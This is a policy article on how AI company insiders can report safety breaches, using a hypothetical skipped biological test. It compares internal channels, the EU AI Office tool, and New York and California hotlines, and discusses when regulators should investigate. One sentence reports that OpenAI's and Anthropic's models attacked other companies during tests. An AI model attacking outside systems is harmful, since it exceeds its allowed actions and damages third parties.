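Anthropic's staff can report safety matters through an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns and an anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to the company's *Voluntary Commitments*. Reports of breaches go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the RSP. The officer will probably understand a technical complaint quickly, but some complaints will be about the officer's own decisions. In the October 2024 version of the RSP, Anthropic promised a way for staff to send reports about the officer's conduct to board members instead.

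The channel's narrow scope is a bigger limitation, because a misleading public statement about a model's dangers could violate SB 53 without breaching the RSP. Other Anthropic policies cover other kinds of misconduct, but the company had not published them when AIWI reviewed the RSP policy, so outsiders could not check whether the whole system met the act's requirements. Letting outside evaluators use the channel, however, would help people SB 53 does not cover.

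### Policies that outsiders cannot read

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to its employees. That is a weak reason, since prospective employees and regulators might also want to know how the company treats critics. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

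AIWI, whose campaign has more than 35 signatories, asks companies to publish first their policies and then their results, such as how many reports they receive and how many whistleblowers have since left. It argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics about their cases, but no AI company publishes its results. An AI company that AIWI has not named sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

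Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight AI companies and gave all of them zero for regular staff training on their whistleblowing policies and zero for independent certification of their whistleblowing systems. Some of these zeros may reflect a lack of public information. Three of the companies received full marks for protecting people who report that the company has broken its own safety framework.

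AIWI reports that a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system, though it does not say how many people it interviewed. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using an official channel. A former insider said that managers at their company were automatically notified when someone took whistleblowing training.

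A larger AIWI survey, developed with Coventry University, is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate reports. AIWI was still recruiting respondents in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results or a sample size since.

The survey's results, when they come, will probably not show what share of all AI employees distrust their company's channel, because people choose whether to take part. Those with a grievance may be more eager to answer, while the most frightened may stay away. Every question is optional, including the one asking for the employer's name. As with any anonymous channel, the less AIWI knows about its respondents, the harder it is to tell whether they work in AI. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet says it monitors metadata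 on how people complete the survey to spot impostors.

### Why more reports can be good news

A company might fear that publishing the number of safety problems its staff report would make it look worse than its competitors. Suppose two developers each have 50 safety problems, and staff report 40 of them at the first company and five at the second. Managers at the first company are unaware of only ten problems, compared with 45 at the second, but the first would look much worse if both published their figures.

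Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether companies with many internal reports later face fewer lawsuits and government fines, using statistical controls for other differences between the companies. NAVEX, whose reporting system Anthropic uses, gave them data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data included the type of problem reported and how managers handled it, but not the text of the reports or anyone's name.

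The companies with the most reports later had fewer lawsuits and fines and paid smaller sums, which suggests that many reports are not mainly a sign of many problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) is the two researchers' account of an earlier version of the study. In that version, a company one standard deviation above another in its use of the system, a substantial difference, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

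According to the researchers, reports let managers deal with problems before they become expensive. Alternatively, well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The earlier version of the study also found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less, which fits either explanation. The study cannot show that a better hotline alone would reduce lawsuits at a badly run company.

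The findings are also less relevant to a skipped biological test than AIWI's campaign suggests. Human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, and workplace safety only 8.1%. These problems usually have a victim who can sue, but a skipped test may not, so a company could ignore every report about its safety framework and still face no lawsuits. The study does give regulators good reason not to treat a high number of internal reports as evidence of guilt. If they did, companies would learn to discourage reports.

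### Does an internal report warn the wrong person?

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. Company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass a complaint on to the government. AIWI, which reports this advice, also cites research by Stephen Kohn and colleagues finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

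The 90% figure doesn't by itself show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would account for nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. The SEC's figure of three-quarters suggests that the share who report internally is high, and it leaves out everyone who reported internally and never went to the SEC. Internal reports may still carry more risk, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report to a regulator that it doesn't know about.

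Anonymity would protect the engineer only partly. OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone, but a company's file system may well record who opened a folder. If only four people looked at the biological results in the three weeks after the release, the manager could easily guess who complained. An anonymous report is safer when it concerns something hundreds of employees could have noticed, such as a model running without monitoring.

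The manager might also delete his chat message or backdate a justification to before the release. A careful investigator would copy the folder and the chat before speaking to him. She could also check the tests for the last five releases, rather than just one, so that her questions did not point to a particular employee. SB 53 does not require either precaution, though both take little effort.

The main argument for reporting internally is speed. If a company has skipped a safety test, its head of testing could order the test on the day the report arrives, whereas the Attorney General would have to find out what the test was, obtain the records and perhaps go to court. If the company has not yet released the model, the faster response could keep the public from being exposed to the danger. An internal report can also clear up a mistake within an hour, for instance if the test was run but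 the results are on another server.

But internal reporting is fast only if somebody acts on the report. Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring, and whatever the executives did in response did not prevent the Hugging Face attack.

The better choice therefore depends mostly on who made the decision. If a middle manager reused the scores to save time, senior staff would probably want to know, and the engineer can get the problem fixed fastest by reporting it internally. If an executive ordered the shortcut to meet a release date, an internal report may go straight to the people responsible, so she has good reason to contact the Attorney General first, as California law allows. AIWI recommends speaking to an independent lawyer before raising anything serious, which seems sensible if she is unsure how far up the decision went.

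She could also report to the company and the Attorney General on the same day. The company could then run the test immediately, and the Attorney General could demand that it preserve the manager's messages. If she uses only the internal channel, she should keep a lawful record of when she reported and what the company answered. A monthly update acknowledging that the test is still missing would help prove that the company knew, which matters if it keeps telling the public that it follows its framework.

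## Hotlines run by regulators

An engineer who reports a skipped safety test outside her company needs an authority that can understand her report and keep her name from her employer. The European Union, New York and California all run hotlines she could use, but only the EU built its hotline specifically for people who work with AI developers.

### The EU's Whistleblower Tool

The European AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq. An engineer in the Paris office of a company that provides general-purpose AI models may use the tool because she is "professionally connected" to the provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the eligible people. An outside evaluator hired by the developer would probably qualify too.

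The tool covers every provider of general-purpose models, including those whose models don't pose systemic risk. According to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool also covers companies that provide or deploy the AI systems the Office supervises directly.

The engineer can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. According to the European Commission, she can then follow the case and answer questions anonymously through a secure inbox. For example, staff can use it to ask which version of the model she means.

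AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The AI Office has voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the EU Whistleblower Directive sets for national authorities. AIWI calls this unprecedented for an EU-level body but says it cannot verify the protections in practice. AIWI also gave some advice on the channel's policies, so it is not a completely independent judge of them.

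According to Pingen, the AI Office should tell the engineer within 14 working days whether it has the authority to handle her case. It probably does, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. If she had reported something outside that authority, the Office would refer the case to a suitable national channel. A referral helps people who chose the wrong authority, but it also means more officials could guess from the details who wrote the report.

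People in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's tool, but they would have to rely mainly on its confidentiality rather than on European law. AIWI compares this openness with that of the SEC, which gave 20% of its whistleblower awards in 2021 to people outside the United States. The AI Office pays no awards, so Americans' reason for reporting to it would have to be its expertise or its powers.

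### Complaints that require a name

The AI Office also runs an AI Act Complaints Tool, which any person or organisation can use. Complainants must identify themselves, give contact details and name the country where the incident occurred. According to the European Commission, the Office may refer a complaint to a national authority only with the complainant's consent.

The Complaints Tool would not help someone report the skipped test, even if she were willing to give her name, because it excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out model providers' duties, including the duty to evaluate. It takes complaints about AI systems, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model, or an AI feature inside one of the largest online platforms.

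Companies that build products on someone else's model have had a third route since 31 July 2026. They may complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must email a signed form and explain why they qualify. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and that the accused company can see the file to defend itself. A start-up that depends on a developer's model may not want to complain about the developer under its own name.

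None of the three routes suits a watchdog such as The Midas Project, which compared OpenAI's framework with its safety reports. Such a nonprofit usually has no professional connection to the developer and isn't building a product on its model. It can still write to the Commission, but there is no dedicated form, reference number or inbox for its complaint. The restrictions spare the AI Office many weak complaints, but they also exclude people who can find a breach by comparing two public documents.

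### New York's portal and the ASSET unit

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). She was probably promoting the whistleblower portal that her office had launched in October 2019, though Our Town Downtown, a local newspaper, wrote that she had opened a portal for these reports. The office welcomed complaints of every kind but particularly wanted them from industries it considered "opaque".

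According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019), users of that portal had to download Tor, free software that hides where their internet traffic comes from. After filing a complaint, they received a unique code that let them exchange private messages with the office. If the system still works this way, it offers the engineer much the same anonymity as the EU's inbox, but her employer might notice if she installed Tor on her work laptop.

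James has few AI-specific laws to apply so far. The RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, so a developer that skipped a test in 2026 did not violate it. Mondaq lists other options for her office in the meantime, including the state's data security law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the office's broad civil powers. These fit a report of a break-in better than a report of a skipped test. But if the company had presented old biological scores as new, the office might investigate the statement as a deceptive business practice.

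On 17 November, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigations elsewhere in her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and that the office was still hiring lawyers for it. It is not clear whether the unit will read the portal's reports about AI companies directly or wait for colleagues to pass them on.

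### California's hotline and incident portal

California's Attorney General has a general whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 allows covered employees to use. A notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations gives the hotline's telephone number. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a separate online portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

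The incident portal is a poor fit for reporting the skipped test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services to include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. The engineer could not truthfully explain why the skipped test qualifies, because a missing test is not on the act's list of incidents, so she should call the Attorney General instead.

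California Labor Code section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the "appropriate government authority". This makes sense for a general hotline, which might receive calls about unpaid wages or polluted water. For violations of SB 53, the appropriate authority is usually the Attorney General's own office, since only that office can sue for the penalty. It is less clear who should handle reports of a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction.

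Section 1102.7 requires the authorities to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, so the institute is not quite right that California's external channels have no confidentiality requirements. But that review may end long before the case does. SB 53 also allows either office to send covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The employee's identity is not on that list, although the act does protect her confidentiality in the Attorney General's published reports. The legislature could close this gap by requiring her consent, as the AI Office does.

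None of these authorities appears to have published how many reports it has received about AI developers. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised annual figures from 1 January 2027. The figures will include only reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, so an accountant's report about a skipped test would not count.

### Does Britain have a place to report?

British law makes it easier for workers to keep their protection if they report to a "prescribed person", a body the government has listed for a particular subject. For example, the Information Commissioner is listed for data protection, and the Health and Safety Executive for dangers to the public from people's work. No body appears to be listed specifically for AI safety, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not seem to be listed for any subject.

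A safety tester in London could still tell the institute about a missing test, but she would have to meet stricter conditions to be protected. For instance, she might need to show that she had already told her employer or reasonably feared that it would destroy the evidence.

Adding the institute to the list would let AI workers report to a body that understands biological tests. However, the institute cannot fine anyone, and it relies largely on developers' cooperation for access to their models before release. Companies might share less with it if it also collected complaints from their staff. The government could reduce this problem by prescribing a separate office that can consult the institute's experts.

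### Should the regulator know who she is?

A report is anonymous if the regulator does not know who made it, and confidential if the regulator knows but promises not to tell. Anonymity prevents officials from leaking the whistleblower's name, and an engineer who distrusts the government might report only if she can stay anonymous.

An anonymous report is harder for a regulator to use because staff cannot easily confirm that the whistleblower works at the company, and they cannot call her as a witness. Anonymity could also complicate a retaliation claim, because she may have to prove that she made the report. A case number or code known only to her helps her prove it, so she should keep it somewhere her employer cannot search.

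Anonymous forms also attract irrelevant and abusive messages. In October 2025, James's office opened a separate portal for information about the conduct of federal immigration officers. Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs* reports that most submissions in a one-month period were irrelevant, and that many consisted of racial slurs sent with fake email addresses. That portal invited the whole public to comment on a bitter political dispute, so a channel for AI workers would probably receive less abuse. Someone would still have to read enough of each message to find the genuine ones.

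A two-way inbox gives the regulator much of what it would gain from knowing a whistleblower's name. Staff can test an anonymous engineer's knowledge with questions that an outsider could not answer, and she can decide later whether to identify herself. A telephone hotline is much less useful for anonymous reports, because staff cannot ask follow-up questions unless the caller rings again.

### One authority or several?

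If a single authority handles reports, an employee can report a concern without first working out which law her employer may have broken. The authority's staff can also notice when two reports concern the same model. One insider who answered an AIWI survey wanted a dedicated channel where people could feel certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate".

*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that state attorneys general create dedicated AI portals instead of adding AI to existing complaint systems, partly to collect more precise information. Frazier has consumers in mind, but the point applies at least as well to insiders, because a general complaint form is unlikely to have a field for the version of a safety framework.

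If only one authority takes reports and it misjudges one, or its leaders are friendly with the company, the employee has nowhere else to go. Several authorities with different powers give her alternatives, but each may assume that another is handling the case, or they may contact the company separately and make her easier to identify.

California has some of the disadvantages of both arrangements. An employee may report a skipped test to the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General can sue over it, but developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The two offices may share these reports, but SB 53 does not require them to. A joint intake desk could send each report to the right office, so employees would not need to know how the two divide the work.

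### Lawyers or engineers at intake?

A lawyer would ask whether the framework allowed the manager to reuse the previous model's scores, while a biologist or machine-learning engineer would ask whether those scores were useful evidence about the new model. The scores might be useful if the developer had changed only the model's tone, but probably not if it had trained the model on many more scientific papers.

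AI workers doubt that governments have such experts. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people responded, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried. Ganz and Koch also report that California's Attorney General had announced plans to hire an AI expert.

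Technical staff cost more and are hard to recruit, and many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would investigate or hope to do so later. The field is so small that one of them might recognise the engineer who wrote a report by her writing style. Lawyers are less likely to have these ties and more likely to notice a deadline or a privileged document, but they may mistake a serious report for a minor dispute about methods and set it aside.

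A lawyer could read each report first, remove details that might identify the sender, and then put the technical questions to an expert with no ties to the company. This extra step could delay urgent cases, so the lawyer would need an expert on call.

### Handling secret model information

Regulators can judge a report faster if they have the test logs and internal messages. But sending this evidence may expose the whistleblower, because the employer may record who copied a file, and documents can contain hidden marks that identify the person who opened them. The regulator also becomes a target for thieves if it stores details of unreleased models or instructions for growing pathogens.

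SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports about internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. It does not expressly set the same rule for employees' reports to the Attorney General, which may be equally sensitive. The act exempts both kinds of report from public records requests, but this does not protect them from hackers or careless handling by staff.

The engineer can reduce the risk by describing a document instead of sending it. If she tells the Attorney General which team holds the test results and roughly when the manager wrote his message, the office can demand the originals from the company, and she doesn't have to copy anything. However, the company may delete the evidence before the demand arrives, so she may have to weigh that danger against the risk of taking a copy, with a lawyer's advice.

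### Intermediaries

AIWI connects insiders, anonymously if they prefer, with lawyers who work for free, and it also provides technical expertise. An adviser can tell the engineer which authority has jurisdiction, remove identifying details from her report, and perhaps convince her that the missing test matters less than she feared. This advice also saves the regulator work.

A lawyer can also submit a report for a client who wants to remain anonymous. The SEC requires anonymous whistleblowers to use a lawyer if they want an award. Its staff can then question the lawyer, who has met the client, and the client can withhold her name from the government until the SEC is ready to pay her.

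However, each intermediary might leak the engineer's identity or delay her report. An organisation that campaigns for stricter rules may also encourage a weak case. American courts generally treat a client's request for legal advice as privileged, but might not extend this privilege to a conversation with a technical adviser unless the lawyer had engaged the adviser. Showing internal test results to an expert outside government would probably not be a protected disclosure either. The engineer should therefore see a lawyer first and put her technical questions in general terms, such as "Can scores from one model stand in for its successor's?"

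Ganz and Koch object that people who report catastrophic risks should not have to depend on charity. A government could pay for an independent advice service without running it, though insiders might trust a government-funded service less.

### What intake staff should ask about the skipped test

If a hotline's form only asked whistleblowers to "describe the violation", they would probably submit either a short, angry complaint or dozens of pages of logs. Intake staff would learn more by asking a few specific questions, provided that whistleblowers could answer them without revealing their identity.

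| Question | Why staff need the answer | What she can safely supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which promise did the company break? | The framework may have changed before the release | The public framework's date and the sentence that promises the test |
| Which model is it? | Its size may decide whether the promise applied | The name and release date of a public model; for an unreleased one, perhaps only a general description |
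| What is missing? | An empty folder is weaker evidence than a decision not to test | That the folder holds no new results, without the exact time she opened it |
| How does she know that the scores are old? | This separates a breach from a filing mistake | That a manager wrote about reusing them, and roughly when, but no screenshot |
| Where else might the results be? | The company may have stored them on another server | The kinds of places she checked |
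| How many people could know this? | Staff must avoid questions that point to her | A rough number, such as "fewer than ten" |
| Has she told anyone at the company? | The company may already suspect her | Yes or no, and whether she gave her name |
| Is the model still in use? | People may be exposed to the danger now | Yes or no |

With these answers, the Attorney General's staff could check the promise against the public framework and decide which records to request. They should not repeat the engineer's wording to the company, and if she has an inbox, they should tell her before they contact the company. If only four people knew about the empty folder, even a carefully worded request might expose her. She might then prefer that the state ask every large developer for its latest biological test results, which would take longer but give her manager less reason to suspect her.

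## What should set off an investigation

A hotline's staff could get good answers to all of these questions and still do nothing with the engineer's report. The law may require them to read it, assess it, investigate it or act on it, and people debating whistleblowing often treat these four duties as one. Reading a report means opening it and recording what it alleges. Assessing it means judging whether the allegation is credible, how serious it would be if true, and whether the authority has power over the matter. Investigating it means gathering evidence that the whistleblower did not supply, for instance by demanding the company's test records or questioning the manager. Acting on it means suing or fining the company, or ordering it to change something.

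An official can read the engineer's message in ten minutes and might assess it in a day with an expert's help, but an investigation could take several people weeks. A law requiring the authority to "respond to every report" could therefore demand almost nothing or far more than the authority can do, depending on whether "respond" means read or investigate.

### Five possible triggers

The table applies five possible triggers to the skipped biological test.

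| Trigger | When the state would have to investigate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any report | When the engineer's message arrives | Rumours and grudges take up as much time as real violations |
| A credible report | When staff conclude that her account is specific and plausible | Staff may misjudge her, or put off deciding |
| A report of grave harm | Probably never, since the model has hurt nobody | It misses violations that precede the harm, and rewards exaggeration |
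| Several matching reports | When a second person reports the same missing test | Perhaps only four people know, and the other three may stay silent |
| The regulator's discretion | Never, though it could choose to | Officials can ignore a strong report without breaking any rule |

A law could count a grave danger as grave harm. The missing test might then qualify because it concerned biological weapons, but nobody knows what it would have shown. Matching reports are good evidence if the people who sent them have not talked to each other. Information escrows rely on this, holding a report sealed until a second one matches it. But waiting for a match makes little sense when the first report describes a document that the state could ask for.

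A duty to investigate also needs someone who can enforce it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law. California's courts can order an official to perform a clear duty, but they rarely tell officials how to use their judgement. A court could easily establish whether the Attorney General's staff had read the engineer's report, but would find it much harder to decide whether they should have believed her.

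### What the state laws require

None of the three state laws requires anyone to investigate a report. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers but "may review" those from the public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* make the same distinction. The Illinois distinction applies to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

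None of these provisions specifies what a "review" involves. It presumably includes some assessment, since opening a report without forming a view of it would hardly count as reviewing it.

Oddly, the state must review a company's report of its own incident but may leave unread an outsider's message that the company is hiding one. SB 53 also does not expressly require the Attorney General to review reports from covered employees, although it protects the employees who send them. The state's hotline law only requires him to refer calls to the right authority.

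Legislators had some reason to treat developers' reports differently, because these will be few and mostly genuine, whereas anyone can fill in a public form. The same reasoning also supports a duty to review reports from covered employees, who are few too and have often seen what they describe. California could add this duty in one sentence, and it would add very little to the Attorney General's work.

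Illinois protects covered employees whether they report to the emergency management agency or the Attorney General, a choice SB 53 does not give Californians. Illinois does not expressly require either office to read the reports.

Severity plays a small role in New York's act. The office that receives incident reports may pass them to other authorities, and the act suggests that it weigh the incident's severity and any continuing risk when deciding whether to do so. The office must also "consider" sending reports to the Attorney General, who "may" then sue. A severe incident is therefore more likely to reach someone with enforcement powers, but that person can still decline to use them.

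Because officials have so much discretion over whether to investigate, outsiders cannot tell whether they rejected a report after considering it or ignored it. California's Attorney General may have studied The Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex and found it weak, or his staff may never have looked at it. A duty to assess reports and tell senders the outcome would at least show them which happened, without forcing the state to investigate.

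### From suspicion to a fine in Europe

The European Commission also decides for itself whether to investigate, but it can start with a fairly easy step and take more demanding ones later.

The AI Office may first suspect a violation because of a whistleblower, an incident report or a complaint. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a well-supported complaint from a company building on someone else's model can give the Office a factual basis for an inquiry. Such a complaint does not oblige the Office to open one. People who use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to complain about an AI system get a reference number, and the Office will tell them if the matter is outside its remit.

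A company can also draw scrutiny without anyone accusing it. According to Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, developers that do not sign the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. Meta declined to sign, so it could face questions that a signatory would not.

The most formal warning is a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for "systemic risk". A majority of members must agree, and the alert must give reasons (SpringLex, *Article 18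 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The panel has 60 members, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, so an expert who wanted to send an alert would have to persuade 30 others. The Commission may use its powers after an alert but does not have to.

Usually the Commission would first send a **request for information** under Article 91. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn the company about fines. The AI Office could use one to ask for the new model's biological test results. If the company presented the old scores as new, that answer could itself lead to a fine.

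The AI Office sent its first such requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. According to Mondaq, one set concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security, so the number of companies asked about safety is unclear.

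Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, and sending a request does not mean it has found a violation.

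As far as is publicly known, neither set of requests depended on a whistleblower. Anyone could check whether a company had published a summary of its training data, and the press had covered the attacks for weeks. The requests therefore show that the AI Office will act on public evidence, but not how it would treat inside information, such as an engineer's report of an empty folder.

The Commission can carry out a **model evaluation** under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, allows it to demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In the engineer's case, the Commission's experts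 could run the missing test themselves to learn whether the model is dangerous, but only the company's records could show why nobody tested it before release.

The Commission "may initiate" formal proceedings, a separate step, if it is considering a fine. It must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply in writing. A company can be liable for intentional or negligent breaches, and for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

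The Commission can act before any of this is finished. For example, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent infringement if the model urgently threatens serious damage to health or safety. A report of grave danger can therefore justify temporary measures while the facts are uncertain. California's SB 53 gives the Attorney General no comparable power, though he could ask a court for an order under other laws.

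Formal proceedings may expose the person who prompted them. Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the file without redactions, and people who volunteered documents count as having agreed to this. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional cases. It is unclear how this rule fits with the anonymity that the AI Office offers whistleblowers, so an engineer should find out before sending anything that could identify her.

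### Who decides what counts as urgent?

American intelligence officers can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress and may add comments. Congress then decides whether to investigate.

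On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director, on 26 August. Atkinson read the law as requiring that Congress receive it by 2 September.

Maguire consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The law at the time defined an urgent concern mainly as a serious problem with an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. The office concluded that a president's telephone call with a foreign leader was not such an activity. The complaint was therefore not an urgent concern, however credible, and the seven-day deadline did not apply.

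Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, but not what it alleged. They received the complaint on 25 September, 23 days after the disputed deadline, following a subpoena and heavy press coverage. The law barred courts from reviewing the Director's decision, so the officer could not have sued to enforce the deadline.

The Office of Legal Counsel made a serious argument that a law about intelligence activities need not cover everything an intelligence officer might learn about the president. It said the Justice Department could deal with any possible crime separately. But nearly 70 inspectors general objected in a joint letter that the opinion would discourage whistleblowers and that Atkinson should have had the final word. Congress has since amended the law, apparently to widen the definition and give the inspector general sole authority to apply it.

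A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. Suppose California had to investigate every credible report that a large developer had broken its framework. A company could reply that its model was just below the computing threshold, or that the promised test applied only to larger models. Officials who wanted to avoid a fight with a major employer might accept either claim without checking the evidence. The engineer who made the report may be unable to disprove it, because the company often holds the necessary figures.

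The legislature could require the Attorney General to obtain those figures before rejecting a credible report on such grounds. This would sometimes waste time on companies the act does not cover, but requesting one number takes far less work than a full investigation. In 2019 the deadline depended on a classification that the government could contest while withholding the complaint. A better rule would have made Maguire forward the complaint on time with his objections attached.

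### Can the accused investigate itself?

The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that receives disclosures from government employees, can make another agency investigate itself. Under section 1213 of title 5 of the US Code, it has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a disclosure reveals wrongdoing, such as a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If it finds that likelihood, the head of the accused agency must investigate and send the Office a written report, normally within 60 days. The report must describe the evidence, any violations and what the agency will do about them.

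The whistleblower can comment on the report. The Special Counsel then judges whether the findings seem reasonable and sends the report, any comments and this assessment to the president and Congress. If the agency produces no report, the Special Counsel tells them so.

California could do something similar by ordering a company to investigate the skipped test and report to the Attorney General. The company already has the records and the experts, so the state would need few staff. A dishonest report could be a second violation under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Europe has already moved partway in this direction. Kodama and Chen write that signatories to the Code of Practice must analyse the root causes of serious incidents and send the AI Office a final report within 60 days of resolving them. This requirement does not cover broken promises that lead to no serious incident.

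One objection is that a company will be lenient with itself. In 2014 the Special Counsel, Carolyn Lerner, complained to President Obama that the Department of Veterans Affairs had often confirmed whistleblowers' accounts of poor care in its hospitals but denied that patients had suffered. She called this a "harmless error" defence. An AI company could likewise argue that the skipped test did no harm, since nobody has been hurt and the model might have passed.

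Ordering a company to investigate itself, like reporting a concern internally, works better when the problem is a middle manager's mistake than when it is an executive's decision. The order could also prompt someone to delete evidence. The state should at least require the company to preserve its records first, and should keep the power to investigate if the company's report is poor.

### Sorting a large number of reports

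The SEC received 24,980 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2024, according to its annual report to Congress. Two people sent more than 14,000 of them (about 56%). The SEC gave awards to 47 people that year, often for information they had supplied much earlier.

The total number of tips is therefore a poor guide to how much wrongdoing people have seen. A duty to investigate every report would also be dangerous, since two people could have determined how the SEC spent most of its time with their tips. Staff can group repeated messages, but they still have to check each one for new information. A trigger based on matching reports would need to count people rather than messages, which is difficult if the senders are anonymous.

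AI regulators will probably receive few reports from insiders, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. They could receive far more complaints from the public, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A regulator that put both in the same queue might take weeks to reach an insider's report.

Screening reports before investigating them saves staff time but can miss serious cases. In an invented example, an authority receives 400 reports a year, of which 20 are true and serious, and each investigation takes 20 staff-days. If screening passes 80% of those 20 reports and 10% of the other 380, the authority investigates 54 reports, of which 16 are true and serious, and misses four serious cases.

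The authority could also screen less strictly. Suppose it then caught 95% of the serious cases but wrongly passed 30% of the rest.

| Rule | Investigations | Serious cases found | Serious cases lost | Staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every report | 400 | 20 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Screen strictly | 54 | 16 | 4 | 1,080 |
| Screen loosely | 133 | 19 | 1 | 2,660 |

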